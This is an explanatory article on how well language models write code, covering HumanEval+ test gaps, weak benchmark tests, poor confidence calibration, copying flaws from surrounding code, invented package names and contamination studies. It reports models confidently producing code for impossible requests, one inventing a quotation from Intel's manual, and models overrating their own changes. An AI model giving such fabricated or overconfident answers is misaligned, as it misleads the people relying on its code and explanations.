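The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as the original. Liu and colleagues put the original average at 9.6 rather than 7.7, partly because four problems each check more than 100 random inputs. Without those four, the average is 7.3.

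"Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?" gives an example in which the task is to return the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT's function finds the common elements and sorts them, but then converts them to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The function passed the original tests because sets such as {2, 3, 4} happen to come out in order. With 6, 8 and 1 in both lists, it returns 8, 1, 6 in standard Python.

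All but a few of the 26 models' scores fell. GPT-J's were:

| Tests | Greedy | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 12.2% | 11.3% | 17.7% | 31.8% |
| HumanEval+ | 10.4% | 9.5% | 15.2% | 25.9% |

The scores on the original tests differ from those in the Codex paper mainly because Liu and colleagues also tried a temperature of 0.6, which worked best for 10 and 100 attempts. Greedy decoding produces one fixed answer per problem, so its percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems. GPT-J passed 20 problems on the original tests and 17 on the new ones, so three of its apparent successes were wrong. GPT-4 passed 145 on the original tests and 125 on the new ones.

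The extra tests also changed some rankings. On the original tests, two open models with 34 billion parameters did no better than ChatGPT, which solved 73.2% of the problems with greedy decoding. On HumanEval+, both did better than ChatGPT, solving 67.1% and 64.6% of the problems compared with its 63.4%.

Choosing tests well mattered more than adding hundreds of them. Liu and colleagues also made a reduced version with about 16 tests per problem, and GPT-J's greedy score on it was the same 10.4%. They tried three ways to choose which tests to keep. Tests that together ran every branch of the reference solution caught none of GPT-J's three false successes, and tests that detected small bugs planted in the reference solutions also caught none. Tests that had exposed wrong programs from other models caught all three, which suggests that different models tend to make the same mistakes.

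Even the answer key had errors. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, or 11% of them. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as empty lists, and three were too slow. One function checks whether a date is valid using this condition:

```python
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python applies `and` before `or`, so the condition rejects the 31st of every month. None of the original tests included such a date. The researchers had to rewrite the reference solutions before using them to judge other programs.

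A vague docstring can cause a sensible program to fail its tests. If the docstring doesn't specify how to handle an empty list, a model can generate code that handles it reasonably but not in the way the tests require. Stating conditions on the inputs helps, but it can't remove every ambiguity.

SWE-bench, a later benchmark in which models fix real bugs in GitHub projects, also has tests that accept wrong code and tests that reject correct code. According to *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the benchmark's 30 leading systems found that about one in five fixes counted as solved were wrong but had passed weak tests. OpenAI separately examined 138 problems that one of its models couldn't solve reliably and found serious defects in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Many of these tests rejected correct fixes.

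Testing a function's results also doesn't show whether the code is secure. Kadam cites a benchmark of server programs in which attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly.

### HumanEval scores in 2026

Michels and colleagues report that the strongest models now solve 95% or more of HumanEval, and that faults in the dataset account for most of the remaining errors. Models of about GPT-J's size have also improved. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), four open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters solved 34.1% to 78.0% of HumanEval+ on one attempt, compared with 10.4% for GPT-J's greedy answers.

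High scores no longer separate models of very different ability. In October 2026 Kadam compared four models on HumanEval+ and on problems from Codeforces contests held after July 1, 2026, too recently for any of the models to have seen them in training:

| Model | HumanEval+ | New contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1% | 27.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 89.2% | 23.0% |
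| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3% | 21.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B score almost the same on HumanEval+, but Opus solves two and a half times as many of the new contest problems. These problems are much harder than HumanEval's, so the lower scores on them alone don't show that the models had memorised the older benchmark. Kadam does think HumanEval+ is probably contaminated, though, and uses it only to connect the results with earlier research.

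HumanEval+ can also mislead researchers about methods for improving code. Kadam tested a procedure in which tools check the code for style and security problems and the model then revises it. The procedure lowered Gemma 4 31B's score on HumanEval+ from 96.1% to 86.1%, which would normally be a strong reason to reject it. But on the new contest problems, the score rose from 27.7% to 28.5%, a change within the margin of error.

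## Why wrong code can look right

Six of GPT-J's eight published palindrome functions give wrong answers or crash in Python 3, yet most of the six would look correct on a quick read. They have sensible names and tidy layouts, and one explains every step in a comment. A model can learn these conventions more easily than the logic because they recur in almost every file.

### What one wrong sign does to the probability

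Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, give an example from GPT-4o. The HumanEval+ task is to move the digits of a number to the right by a given number of places, with digits that fall off the end returning at the front. If the shift is greater than the number of digits, the function should return the digits reversed. GPT-4o's answer needed a change to one token, `>=`. This function makes the same mistake:

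```python
def circular_shift(x, shift):
    s = str(x)
    if shift >= len(s):
        return s[::-1]
    return s[-shift:] + s[:-shift]
```

Replacing `>=` with `>` makes the code above correct. The two versions differ only when the shift equals the number of digits. Shifting the digits of 12 by two places should give "12" again, but the code above returns "21".

An example with invented probabilities shows how little this changes the score a model gives a function. Suppose the function has 40 tokens, and the model gives 0.6 to `>=`, 0.4 to `>` and 0.95 to each of the other 39 tokens. The last column is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which ranks functions in the same order as the average log-probability.

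| Version | Correct? | Average probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| `>=`, ordinary names | No | 93.9% |
| `>`, ordinary names | Yes | 93.0% |
| `>`, one unusual name with a probability of 0.05 | Yes | 86.4% |

The name moves the average by more than six points even though it has no effect on the result, while the sign, which determines whether the function works, moves the average by less than one point.

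Many real failures are almost as close to correct. GPT-4o failed 25 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems, and Gros and Devanbu had stronger models repair the failures with as few changes as possible. The 22 successful repairs changed 7.5 tokens on average, or 16% of the solution. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems, the average repair changed 97 tokens, or 46%, which suggests that wrong answers to hard problems are often wrong throughout.

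### Ranking programs by probability

A completion's probability still carries some information about whether it is correct. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, choosing among 100 Codex-S completions by mean log-probability raised the success rate from 37.7% to 44.5%, about a sixth of the gain from choosing with the unit tests.

When Chen and colleagues ranked completions by the sum of their log-probabilities instead of the mean, the top choice could be slightly worse than a random one, probably because every extra token lowers the sum and so favours short completions. They also tried ranking with a version of Codex that writes docstrings, choosing the completion from which it was most likely to reproduce the original docstring. This beat a random choice but not ranking by mean log-probability.

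Newer models' confidence is no better a guide to whether their code is correct. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* compared the average probability that four models gave to their own tokens in programs that passed and programs that failed. On HumanEval+, CodeLlama's averages were 96.2% for correct programs and 95.6% for wrong ones. On BigCodeBench, which tests practical library tasks, its average was higher for wrong programs (95.6%) than for correct ones (94.3%). None of the tenth of CodeLlama's BigCodeBench programs with the highest confidence worked, and the same was true of Qwen2.5-Coder.

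Filtering by confidence did help CodeLlama on MBPP+, a set of short problems with extended tests. Keeping only the tenth of its programs in which it was most confident raised the success rate from 46.0% to 65.8%. OpenCoder, the most accurate of the four models there, did not improve. The study also tested 23 measures of uncertainty and scored them by AUC, the chance that a random failing program gets a higher uncertainty score than a random passing one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and no measure exceeded 0.70.

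Training a model to follow instructions can make it more confident in wrong code. The instruction-tuned version of OpenCoder gave its wrong MBPP+ programs an average token probability of 92.2%, compared with 86.9% for the version without this training. Its confidence was no better at separating right programs from wrong ones.

One reason for the weak results is that averaging uncertainty over a whole program hides the few tokens that matter. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) calls this problem token fragility and proposes a score based on only the program's five most uncertain tokens. On Qwen3-14B, this score predicted failure as well as the best method borrowed from research on prose, which compares many samples, with less than a third of the computation. Uncertainty in the code tokens had an AUC of 0.716, but uncertainty in the comments had an AUC of 0.375, which is worse than guessing because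 programs with more predictable comments were more likely to be wrong.

Models' internal activations contain more information about errors in code than their probabilities do. Gros and Devanbu tried to predict which lines of GPT-4o's code would need changing. Raw token probabilities had an AUC of 0.61, while a probe on the activations of a separate 500-million-parameter model processing the same code reached 0.76. But when they trained the probe only on other kinds of problem and tested it on functions from real GitHub projects, it reached 0.66, against 0.63 for the raw probabilities.

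### Copying mistakes from the surrounding code

If a prompt contains mistakes, the model is likely to continue it with code that contains more mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving Codex prompts with example code that was either correct or subtly wrong. The bugs were of a kind common on GitHub, such as loops that run one step too far or single-character typos, and the buggy code often ran without an error message.

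Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Telling it to write correct code narrowed the gap a little but didn't close it. Chen and colleagues argued that the model was able to write better code than it did after buggy examples, since it did so after correct ones. They thought it unlikely that the buggy prompts simply confused the model by being unusual, because GitHub contains so much poor code. The growing gap also fits the idea that the model imitates the quality of the code it continues, since a larger model should be better at detecting that quality.

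Models can reproduce a bug from their training data even when it isn't in the prompt. The training data often contains both the original version of a function and its later repair. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) describes a case where GPT-3.5 completed a function with the original, faulty call.

The strongest models of 2026 still copy from context. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, systems that let a model explore a project, edit files and run commands over many steps. They looked at vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, and changed only the security of the existing code while keeping the task the same.

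In one experiment with 96 tasks, agents wrote a new web application in a folder that already held unrelated applications. When those applications were insecure, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure was 3.4% lower on average than in an empty folder. The effect was much larger in the other experiment, which used 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed a piece of code where a memory error had once occurred and asked the agent to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included a safeguard, such as a check that an index stays within bounds, or lacked it. Without the safeguard, the share of secure answers was 35.4% lower on average. Every agent they tested was affected, including ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

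Warnings about the existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it, as with Codex five years earlier. The agents could apparently have done better, since they identified the flaw 69.9% of the time when Sun and colleagues asked them to review their own vulnerable code. When asked to explain the code, they attributed the choice to similar code in the project 76.5% of the time. Neighbouring code with flaws that couldn't occur in the new task had little effect, so the agents were mostly copying particular patterns rather than matching a general level of quality. The experiments compared different agents rather than different sizes of one model, so they don't test whether the gap still grows with size.

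Messy code is less of a problem for coding agents than wrong code. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi (2026) made pairs of projects that differ in how clean their code is but behave identically, so the messy versions had no extra functional bugs for an agent to copy. In 660 trials, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, succeeded equally often on both versions, though it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens on the clean ones. Trivedi works for SonarSource, which sells tools for improving code quality, so finding no difference in success goes against the company's commercial interest.

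### Requests that no short function can satisfy

Several of GPT-J's prompts described functions that are impossible, or nearly impossible, to write. `is_bird(img)` needs a trained image-recognition model, and `is_sarcasm(s)` needs a reliable test for sarcasm. The docstring of `get_random_number()` specifies a number "guaranteed to be random", which no ordinary function can guarantee.

All the published answers are code. A sarcasm detector returns `True` only for strings that begin with "s" and end with "ar", such as "sugar". A bird detector searches what should be an image for words such as "baboon" and "shark". A random-number function draws a number between 0 and 1, then returns 0 if it is above 0.9 and 1 otherwise, so it returns 1 about 90% of the time.

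GPT-J was unlikely to do anything but attempt the function, because a docstring in a Python file nearly always comes before an attempt, and the closest thing to a refusal is a placeholder such as `raise NotImplementedError`. Chat assistants sometimes decline in words. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that, of 450 programming conversations in which people asked for things the assistant couldn't do, 138 (31%) contained an explicit refusal such as "I cannot". The sample over-represents refusals because it favours conversations in which the assistant didn't simply supply a program.

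Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, measured refusals more directly by giving 17 open-weight models 270 impossible requests that they had written in six programming languages. Some requests contradicted a theorem, for example by asking for an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others named a software package that doesn't exist. Another 91 requests were nearly identical to these but possible. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

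The models wrote code with no basis in fact for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. For the other 15%, they gave a reasonable answer without refusing, such as correcting a misspelled package name. They wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 requests that could be fulfilled. The rate of baseless code ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3, which has 428 billion parameters, to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. The study didn't include the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

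Larger models were much better at recognising requests that were theoretically impossible. Models with 7 billion parameters or fewer wrote baseless code for 84% of these requests, compared with 32% for models with at least 80 billion. Wording also mattered. Requests phrased as routine work, such as an example for internal documentation, produced baseless code 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests from someone learning the language.

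About a fifth of the baseless answers included a warning that the task might be impossible or the package might not exist, but still gave the code. Models can evidently detect a problem without acting on it. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* reports a similar result for ordinary problems, where explicitly allowing models to decline didn't reliably make them decline the ones they got wrong.

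Vague requests cause a less obvious form of the same failure. In *ClarEval* (2026), a test of whether coding agents ask for clarification, agents' most common error on single requests was to assume a likely meaning and write the code without asking. An agent asked to "clean up" some data might use `dropna`, which deletes incomplete rows, without checking that the user wanted to lose them.

### Libraries that don't exist

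Dasu and colleagues found much less improvement with size when the request named a plausible but imaginary piece of software. The rate of baseless code was 88% for the smallest models and 61% for the largest. It depended heavily on the language's collection of packages:

| Imaginary item | All 17 models | Models with 80 billion parameters or more |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript package (npm) | 94% | 87% |
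| Rust package | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| Python package (PyPI) | 63% | 50% |
| Java programming interface | 33% | 15% |

In one request, a user on a deadline wanted to load settings with the npm package `dotenv-vault-lite`, which does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, treated it as real and replied with an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models made the same mistake. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone could register the name and publish malicious code under it, and anyone who ran the installation command would install that code.

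A model can work out that a request contradicts a theorem, but it can't tell from a well-formed package name whether anyone has published the package. The models did notice visible defects, accepting a misspelled version of a real package only 14% of the time. Checking the package registry would catch many invented names, but not all. In 18% of the baseless answers about imaginary software, the code used only real components, and the imaginary name appeared in a comment, a function name or the explanation.

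These rates don't measure how often models invent libraries on their own, because the researchers put the false names in the prompts. The possible requests give a better measure. The models wrote something baseless for about 5% of them, from none for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 16% for CodeLlama 7B. Nearly three-quarters of the baseless answers included an attempt to install, import or call something that doesn't exist.

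### Mistakes that some languages hide

A program that uses an invented package usually fails as soon as someone tries to run it. Other mistakes produce an error message in one programming language and a wrong answer in another. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected 86,726 generated programs that failed to compile or crashed, written in C, C++, Java and Rust for 1,651 contest-style problems. The seven models, none among the newest, were GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and three versions of Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the errors by type and matched human labels exactly on 81% to 91% of a test sample, depending on the language and kind of error.

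The most common compilation errors were missing imports, which made up 57% of those in C++, and values of the wrong type, which made up 43% of those in Java and Rust. The crashes varied even more between languages:

| Share of crashes | C | C++ | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing outside a list or block of memory | 51% | 60% | 46% | 28% |
| Number too large for its type | 5% | 4% | 5% | 44% |
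| Input in an unexpected format | 1% | 4% | 26% | 22% |
| Out of memory | 32% | 11% | 2% | 1% |

In its debugging mode, Rust checks for oversized numbers and stops the program, while C, C++ and Java usually carry on with a wrong value. Rust's high share of these errors therefore doesn't mean that models are worse at arithmetic in Rust. Languages also differ in how they handle unexpected input. The input functions that models commonly use in C and C++ skip blank lines and spaces, so a program that misreads its input may print the wrong answer, while Java and Rust programs tend to stop with an error.

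The models often fixed the visible error, but the program was still wrong. After a failure, most of the models saw the test results and could try again up to twice. Of the programs with a missing import, 12% ended up passing every test, 20% still had the error, and 68% no longer had it but still failed. For every type of crash, fewer than 10% of the programs ended up correct.

Better models make fewer mistakes that a compiler can catch. In C++, gpt-oss-120b made 102 compilation errors, only one of them a missing import, while the general 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 made 2,486. Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that ran but gave the wrong answer, because classifying those errors requires working out what each program was meant to do, which a programmer reading generated code also has to do.

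### Why readers trust it

Good names and comments take a human programmer some effort, so a reader can reasonably treat them as a sign that the author was also careful with the logic. They are much weaker evidence of correct logic when a language model wrote the code, because the model produces a helpful comment the same way it produces any other likely text.

GPT-J's published functions include several misleading comments. The most thoroughly commented palindrome function compares only the first and last characters, and its last comment states this wrong rule as fact. One bird detector has eight lines of comments, mostly about comparing the photo with a template that neither the prompt nor the function defines. A random-number function starts its generator from the system clock, which, according to its comment, makes the same number come up repeatedly. It has the opposite effect because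 the clock keeps changing.

Explanations from much larger models can be more convincing. Dasu and colleagues asked for code that relies on a guarantee that Intel processors don't give, and gpt-oss-120b supported the guarantee with an invented quotation from Intel's manual. Across the study, 43% of the baseless answers contained code that would compile and run, and the false part was only in a comment, a name or the accompanying text. Running such code wouldn't reveal the problem unless someone tested the specific claim.

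Chen and colleagues warned in 2021 that users, especially beginners, might rely too much on Codex because its suggestions can look correct without doing what the user intended. They expected automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, to become harder to prevent as models improved. A reviewer who rarely finds a mistake has less reason to keep looking for one. The amount of code to review has also grown. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 68% of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents daily at work.

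Highlighting doubtful code might help. Gros and Devanbu cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which programmers benefited from highlights on the tokens most likely to need changing. The researchers chose those tokens based on repairs people had made. A tool would have to predict the repairs, and a model's own token probabilities predict them poorly.

Controlled tests show that reading a plausible solution can raise a model reviewer's confidence without improving its judgement. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult changes to real software projects. The same models then estimated each attempt's chance of success, either from the task and the existing code alone or after reading the proposed change. The study measured their judgement by AUC, the chance that a successful attempt got a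 higher estimate than a failed one.

| Model | Changes that worked | Average estimate after reading the change | AUC before reading | AUC after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Reading the change made each model slightly worse at telling successes from failures, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before seeing any code, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk as not knowing the exact name of an internal setting. After reading a tidy implementation, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

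Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewers to search for bugs before giving an estimate. On a task about search results in a library catalogue, an ordinary review gave a one-line change an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting review found that another part of the program would still drop the new field, and gave the change a 25% chance. This change failed too. Across all three models, the share of failed changes that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad changes by about the same amount, so the reviews became more pessimistic but no more accurate at finding failures.

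## Recalled code and recombined code

Code can look competent and still be wrong, possibly because the model copied it from a program written for another purpose. In 2021, one reader of Woolf's examples wrote on an online forum that GPT-J seemed to be searching Stack Overflow and returning a random answer, not really writing code. Another reader searched Google for the outputs and generally found no direct copies, and added that even copying code and changing the variable names to fit would be impressive if it worked reliably.

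GPT-J can't search anything while it runs. All it keeps from its training text is the values of its parameters. The first reader's idea therefore has to mean recall, where those parameters make one particular stretch of training text the likeliest continuation. The alternative is recombination, where the model joins patterns that it learned from many programs. A single function can involve both, but the two ideas predict different results:

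| Test | If the model recalls | If the model recombines |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training text for the output | The whole function turns up | Common fragments turn up, but often not the whole |
| Set a problem whose solution isn't in the training text | It usually fails | It often succeeds |
| Change a familiar problem slightly | It gives the old solution or fails | It usually adapts |

The Google searches were a weak version of the first test. One search was for `(s[0:length] == s[length::-1])`, from one of the two palindrome functions that work in Python 3. This string is largely punctuation, which web search engines mostly ignore. A search for exact text can also miss a lightly edited copy. In *CODECLEANER*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that 41% of the text of a function from scikit-learn, a popular Python library, matched the Stack, a large public collection of GitHub code.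 Rewriting three variable names in another style, such as `currentRow` for `current_row`, cut the match to 21%. Swapping the two branches of an if-statement then cut it to zero without changing what the function did.

GPT-J's mistakes are another clue that it may not have copied its code. Its palindrome functions contain errors, such as comparing a character with itself, that are unlikely in a popular Stack Overflow answer, though people also post broken code when they ask for help.

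### Passages that GPT-J memorised

Because the Pile is public, researchers can test models for recall of it. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginning of a passage from the Pile and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. On random passages of 1,000 tokens, GPT-J reproduced the last 50 about 7% of the time. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that wasn't trained on the Pile, did so 2% of the time, mostly on predictable text such as number sequences. The researchers concluded that GPT-J could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile that GPT-2 XL couldn't.

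Memorisation increased with model size, prompt length and the number of times a passage occurred in the Pile. In a sample weighted towards repeated passages, GPT-J reproduced 33% of passages from 50-token prompts and 65% from 450-token prompts. Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the Pile.

Models of every size had memorised some passages, including code snippets and software licences. Out of four models, only GPT-J reproduced a passage of C code from the Linux kernel that registers a cryptographic template. It recalled the continuation exactly, first taking a lock and then looping through the list of templates. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo recombined code instead, writing a similar loop that looked right but was wrong because it went through a different list and left out the lock.

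Woolf's prompts were much shorter than the ones that produced the most memorised text. A signature and a one-line docstring fit thousands of files, so they are unlikely to make the model reproduce one of them unless the same code appears in many. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 report that GitHub Copilot rarely produced memorised code in ordinary use, and did so mostly after long excerpts that closely resembled its training data.

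### HumanEval solutions in the Pile

Recall can also distort test scores. If a benchmark's problems or solutions are in a model's training text, which researchers call *contamination*, a high score may partly reflect memory. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched for HumanEval's reference solutions in the GitHub part of the Pile:

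1. They moved a window the length of the solution through the code one character at a time. They scored each stretch of code by edit distance, scaled so that 100 means identical.
2. They kept the 500 closest stretches and compared their syntax trees with the solution's, using Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in programming courses. A syntax tree represents the grammatical structure of code, so this comparison ignores names and spacing.
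3. They took the higher of the two scores, and counted a solution as seen if it scored 100.

Comparing syntax trees can find a copied solution with different variable names, but it misses one that somebody has commented out, because commented-out code has no syntax tree. Edit distance can find that copy.

By this measure, 20 of the 164 HumanEval solutions, or 12.2%, were in the Pile. Riddell and colleagues then looked at how models trained on the Pile did on familiar and unfamiliar problems. They ranked the problems by the average score of the ten closest matches and compared the top and bottom tenths, which have about 16 problems each:

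| Model | All problems | Most familiar tenth | Least familiar tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.7% | 43.8% | 0% |
| Pythia-12B | 9.8% | 56.3% | 0% |
| CodeGen-NL-16B | 14.6% | 62.5% | 0% |

Without the 20 matched problems, Pythia-12B's score fell from 9.8% to 4.2%, and CodeGen-NL's fell from 14.6% to 8.3%. These percentages imply that Pythia-12B solved 10 of the 20 matched problems and 6 of the other 144.

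Riddell and colleagues didn't test GPT-J, but it would probably show a similar gap, because it was trained on the same text as the Pythia models, is close in size to Pythia-6.9B and had a HumanEval score close to Pythia-12B's. Its successes were concentrated in a few problems, which could be because those problems were familiar or because they were the easiest.

### What a match can prove

These matches exist because other programmers had written the same code for their own purposes. None is a leaked copy of HumanEval, because Gao and colleagues had finished the Pile before OpenAI published the benchmark. Eight of the solutions had ten or more perfect matches, and several of those are so short that repetition is inevitable. One is `return x + y`, another is `return ''.join(strings)`, which joins a list of strings, and a third is the standard three-line method for finding the greatest common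 divisor of two numbers.

Other matches are false. One problem asks for the product of the last digits of two numbers, and its solution is `return abs(a % 10) * abs(b % 10)`. It scored 100 against this line, which compares two differences:

```python
return abs(fa - f0) < abs(fb - f0)
```

Another false match involves a problem that asks for code to undo a function that rotates each group of three characters. The solution applies the same function twice more, and it matched an unrelated line that also calls one function on the result of another. Seeing such a line in training would do little to help a model solve the problem.

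The method also misses matches, because Riddell and colleagues searched only the GitHub part of the Pile and only for one solution to each problem. They therefore describe their results as a minimum, although the false matches raise the number.

Problems whose solutions appear in the training text may also be easier. Riddell and colleagues checked this on MBPP, the other set of short problems, using models trained on different text. StarCoderBase-15.5B was trained on the Stack, which contained matches for 104 of the 500 MBPP problems they used. It solved 71.2% of those and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL-16B, which was trained on the Pile, solved only 11.5% of the same 104, compared with 19.6% of all 500. The 104 problems were therefore not easier for a model that had mostly not seen their solutions, which is good evidence that seeing a solution helped StarCoderBase.

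The check can't show whether the large gap on HumanEval comes from familiarity, easiness or both. StarCoderBase solved 80.0% of the 20 problems with matches in the Pile and 23.6% of the others, much the same pattern as the models trained on the Pile. But 16 of the 20 also have matches in the Stack, so StarCoderBase had probably seen those solutions too, and its high score doesn't show that the problems are easy. The remaining four problems are too few to settle the question.

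Having the solution in the training text may not help much by itself. One MBPP problem asks for the sum *n* + (*n* − 2) + (*n* − 4) and so on. The Stack contains the reference solution at least ten times, once with the same function name, but StarCoderBase still wrote a loop that adds up every number below *n*. Riddell and colleagues suggest that the hard part was understanding the description.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, tested whether models do better on a function when its code, but not its description, was in their training text. They took functions from the training text of StarCoder and the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA and wrote new descriptions for them. For comparison, they made copies with some of the names changed in both the description and the code. The models did no better on the original functions than on the altered copies.

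When the original description had appeared directly before the code in the training text, both models scored 5.6% to 21.8% higher on the originals, depending on the model, language and measure. These are relative differences between low scores. For example, LLaMA's score for Python on CrystalBLEU, a variant of BLEU for code, rose from 5.98 to 6.98 out of 100. Like BLEU, these measures don't show whether the code works.

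Yang and colleagues also trained a 150-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch and deliberately mixed test questions and answers into its training text. It beat an uncontaminated copy when they tested it directly, but the advantage disappeared after further training on up to 100,000 other examples of each task, so contamination doesn't always raise a score.

These results weaken the case that recall explains the HumanEval gap, because Riddell and colleagues matched only solutions and didn't check whether similar descriptions accompanied the matching code. The most likely explanation for GPT-J's results is that it did well on short functions that many programmers had written, often under similar names and descriptions. This is a narrower ability than a score on new problems seems to show, though it is far better than answering at random.

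### Common numbers and GPT-J's arithmetic

GPT-J's accuracy at arithmetic similarly depends on how common the numbers are in its training data, the Pile. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-J questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second between 1 and 50, and counted how often each number appears in the Pile. GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between 23 and 24, though a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well with both.

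With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the tenth of numbers most common in the Pile than for the least common tenth. The gap grew to 89.9 points when the researchers instead counted how often the first number and the correct answer appear within a few words of each other. Even the less common numbers in the test occur in the Pile on the order of millions of times.

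Addition looked more like a general skill. GPT-J got 88.2% of the sums right, and the accuracy gap between common and uncommon numbers was 16.8 points. Converting decades to years only requires appending a zero, and with eight examples GPT-J did this almost perfectly, with a very small gap.

Part of the multiplication gap may be due to difficulty, since common numbers probably include 1, 2 and 10, which are easy to multiply by. But the gap seems too large for that to explain all of it. Writing code avoids the problem, as it does with reversing strings, because GPT-J only has to write `return a * b` and Python does the multiplication.

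### Changing a familiar problem

Researchers can test for recall without access to the training text by using problems published after a model's training data ends, as Kadam did with the new Codeforces contests. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) cites three studies in which models did worse on contest problems from after that date, and attributes the drop to likely contamination. Later problems can also be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop.

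Another way to test for memorised code is to alter the prompt slightly. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. They made increasingly strong changes to the prompts, all of which a person would ignore or fail to notice, and recorded the largest drop in performance from one step to the next. They reasoned that performance should collapse suddenly if a model had memorised the answer, but decline gradually if it had learned the skill.

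StarCoder had some of the largest drops, up to 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming contest problems. That is a good sign for the method, because StarCoder's developers had included APPS in its training data. Qwen2.5-Coder stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. More surprisingly, scores were only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs that researchers often suspect has leaked into training data. Scores on other tests of program repair were 0.5 to 0.8.

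Djiré and colleagues conclude that models may be generalizing on Defects4J and not just remembering it, but the drop in performance when the prompt changes can't establish that alone. They acknowledge that a large drop can also mean the model never learned the skill well. A small drop is ambiguous too, because a model that does badly on the original prompt can't drop much further.

A sharper test changes what the program has to do. For *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 change one piece of logic in each reference solution and rewrite the description to match, keeping the wording and inputs as close to the original as possible. For Woolf's prompt, the new task might be to write a function that returns `True` when a string is *not* a palindrome. A model that relies on the familiar solution would still write `return s == s[::-1]`.

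They did this for the 378 problems of MBPP+ and the 1,140 of BigCodeBench, and ran the new solutions against new tests. Four experienced programmers judged the new version about as hard as the old one for 91% of the MBPP+ problems and 79% of the BigCodeBench problems. The rest were split almost evenly between harder and easier. As a control, GPT-5 also reworded the original descriptions without changing the task. The table shows how far the success rates of Qwen and Llama models fell on average, relative to the original problems:

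| Change | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same task | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Similar wording, different task | 11.8% | 45.9% |

The models handled new wording much better than new logic. The larger models handled changes to the simpler MBPP+ problems well. Llama 3.1 70B solved 69.8% of the originals and did no worse on the changed versions, but its success rate fell by 37% on BigCodeBench.

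Zhang and colleagues use the term *harmful memorization* for a model that solves the original problem, fails the changed one and writes code close to the original solution. They stress that the term describes behaviour and doesn't show that the problem was in the training data. The models' code for the changed BigCodeBench problems wasn't very close to the original solutions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was about 0.27 for the general Qwen2.5 models and 0.32 for the versions specialised in code, so many failures were probably not copies of the old answer. The changed tasks may also require things that programmers rarely want, and a model that recombines common patterns would find those harder even if it had never seen the original.

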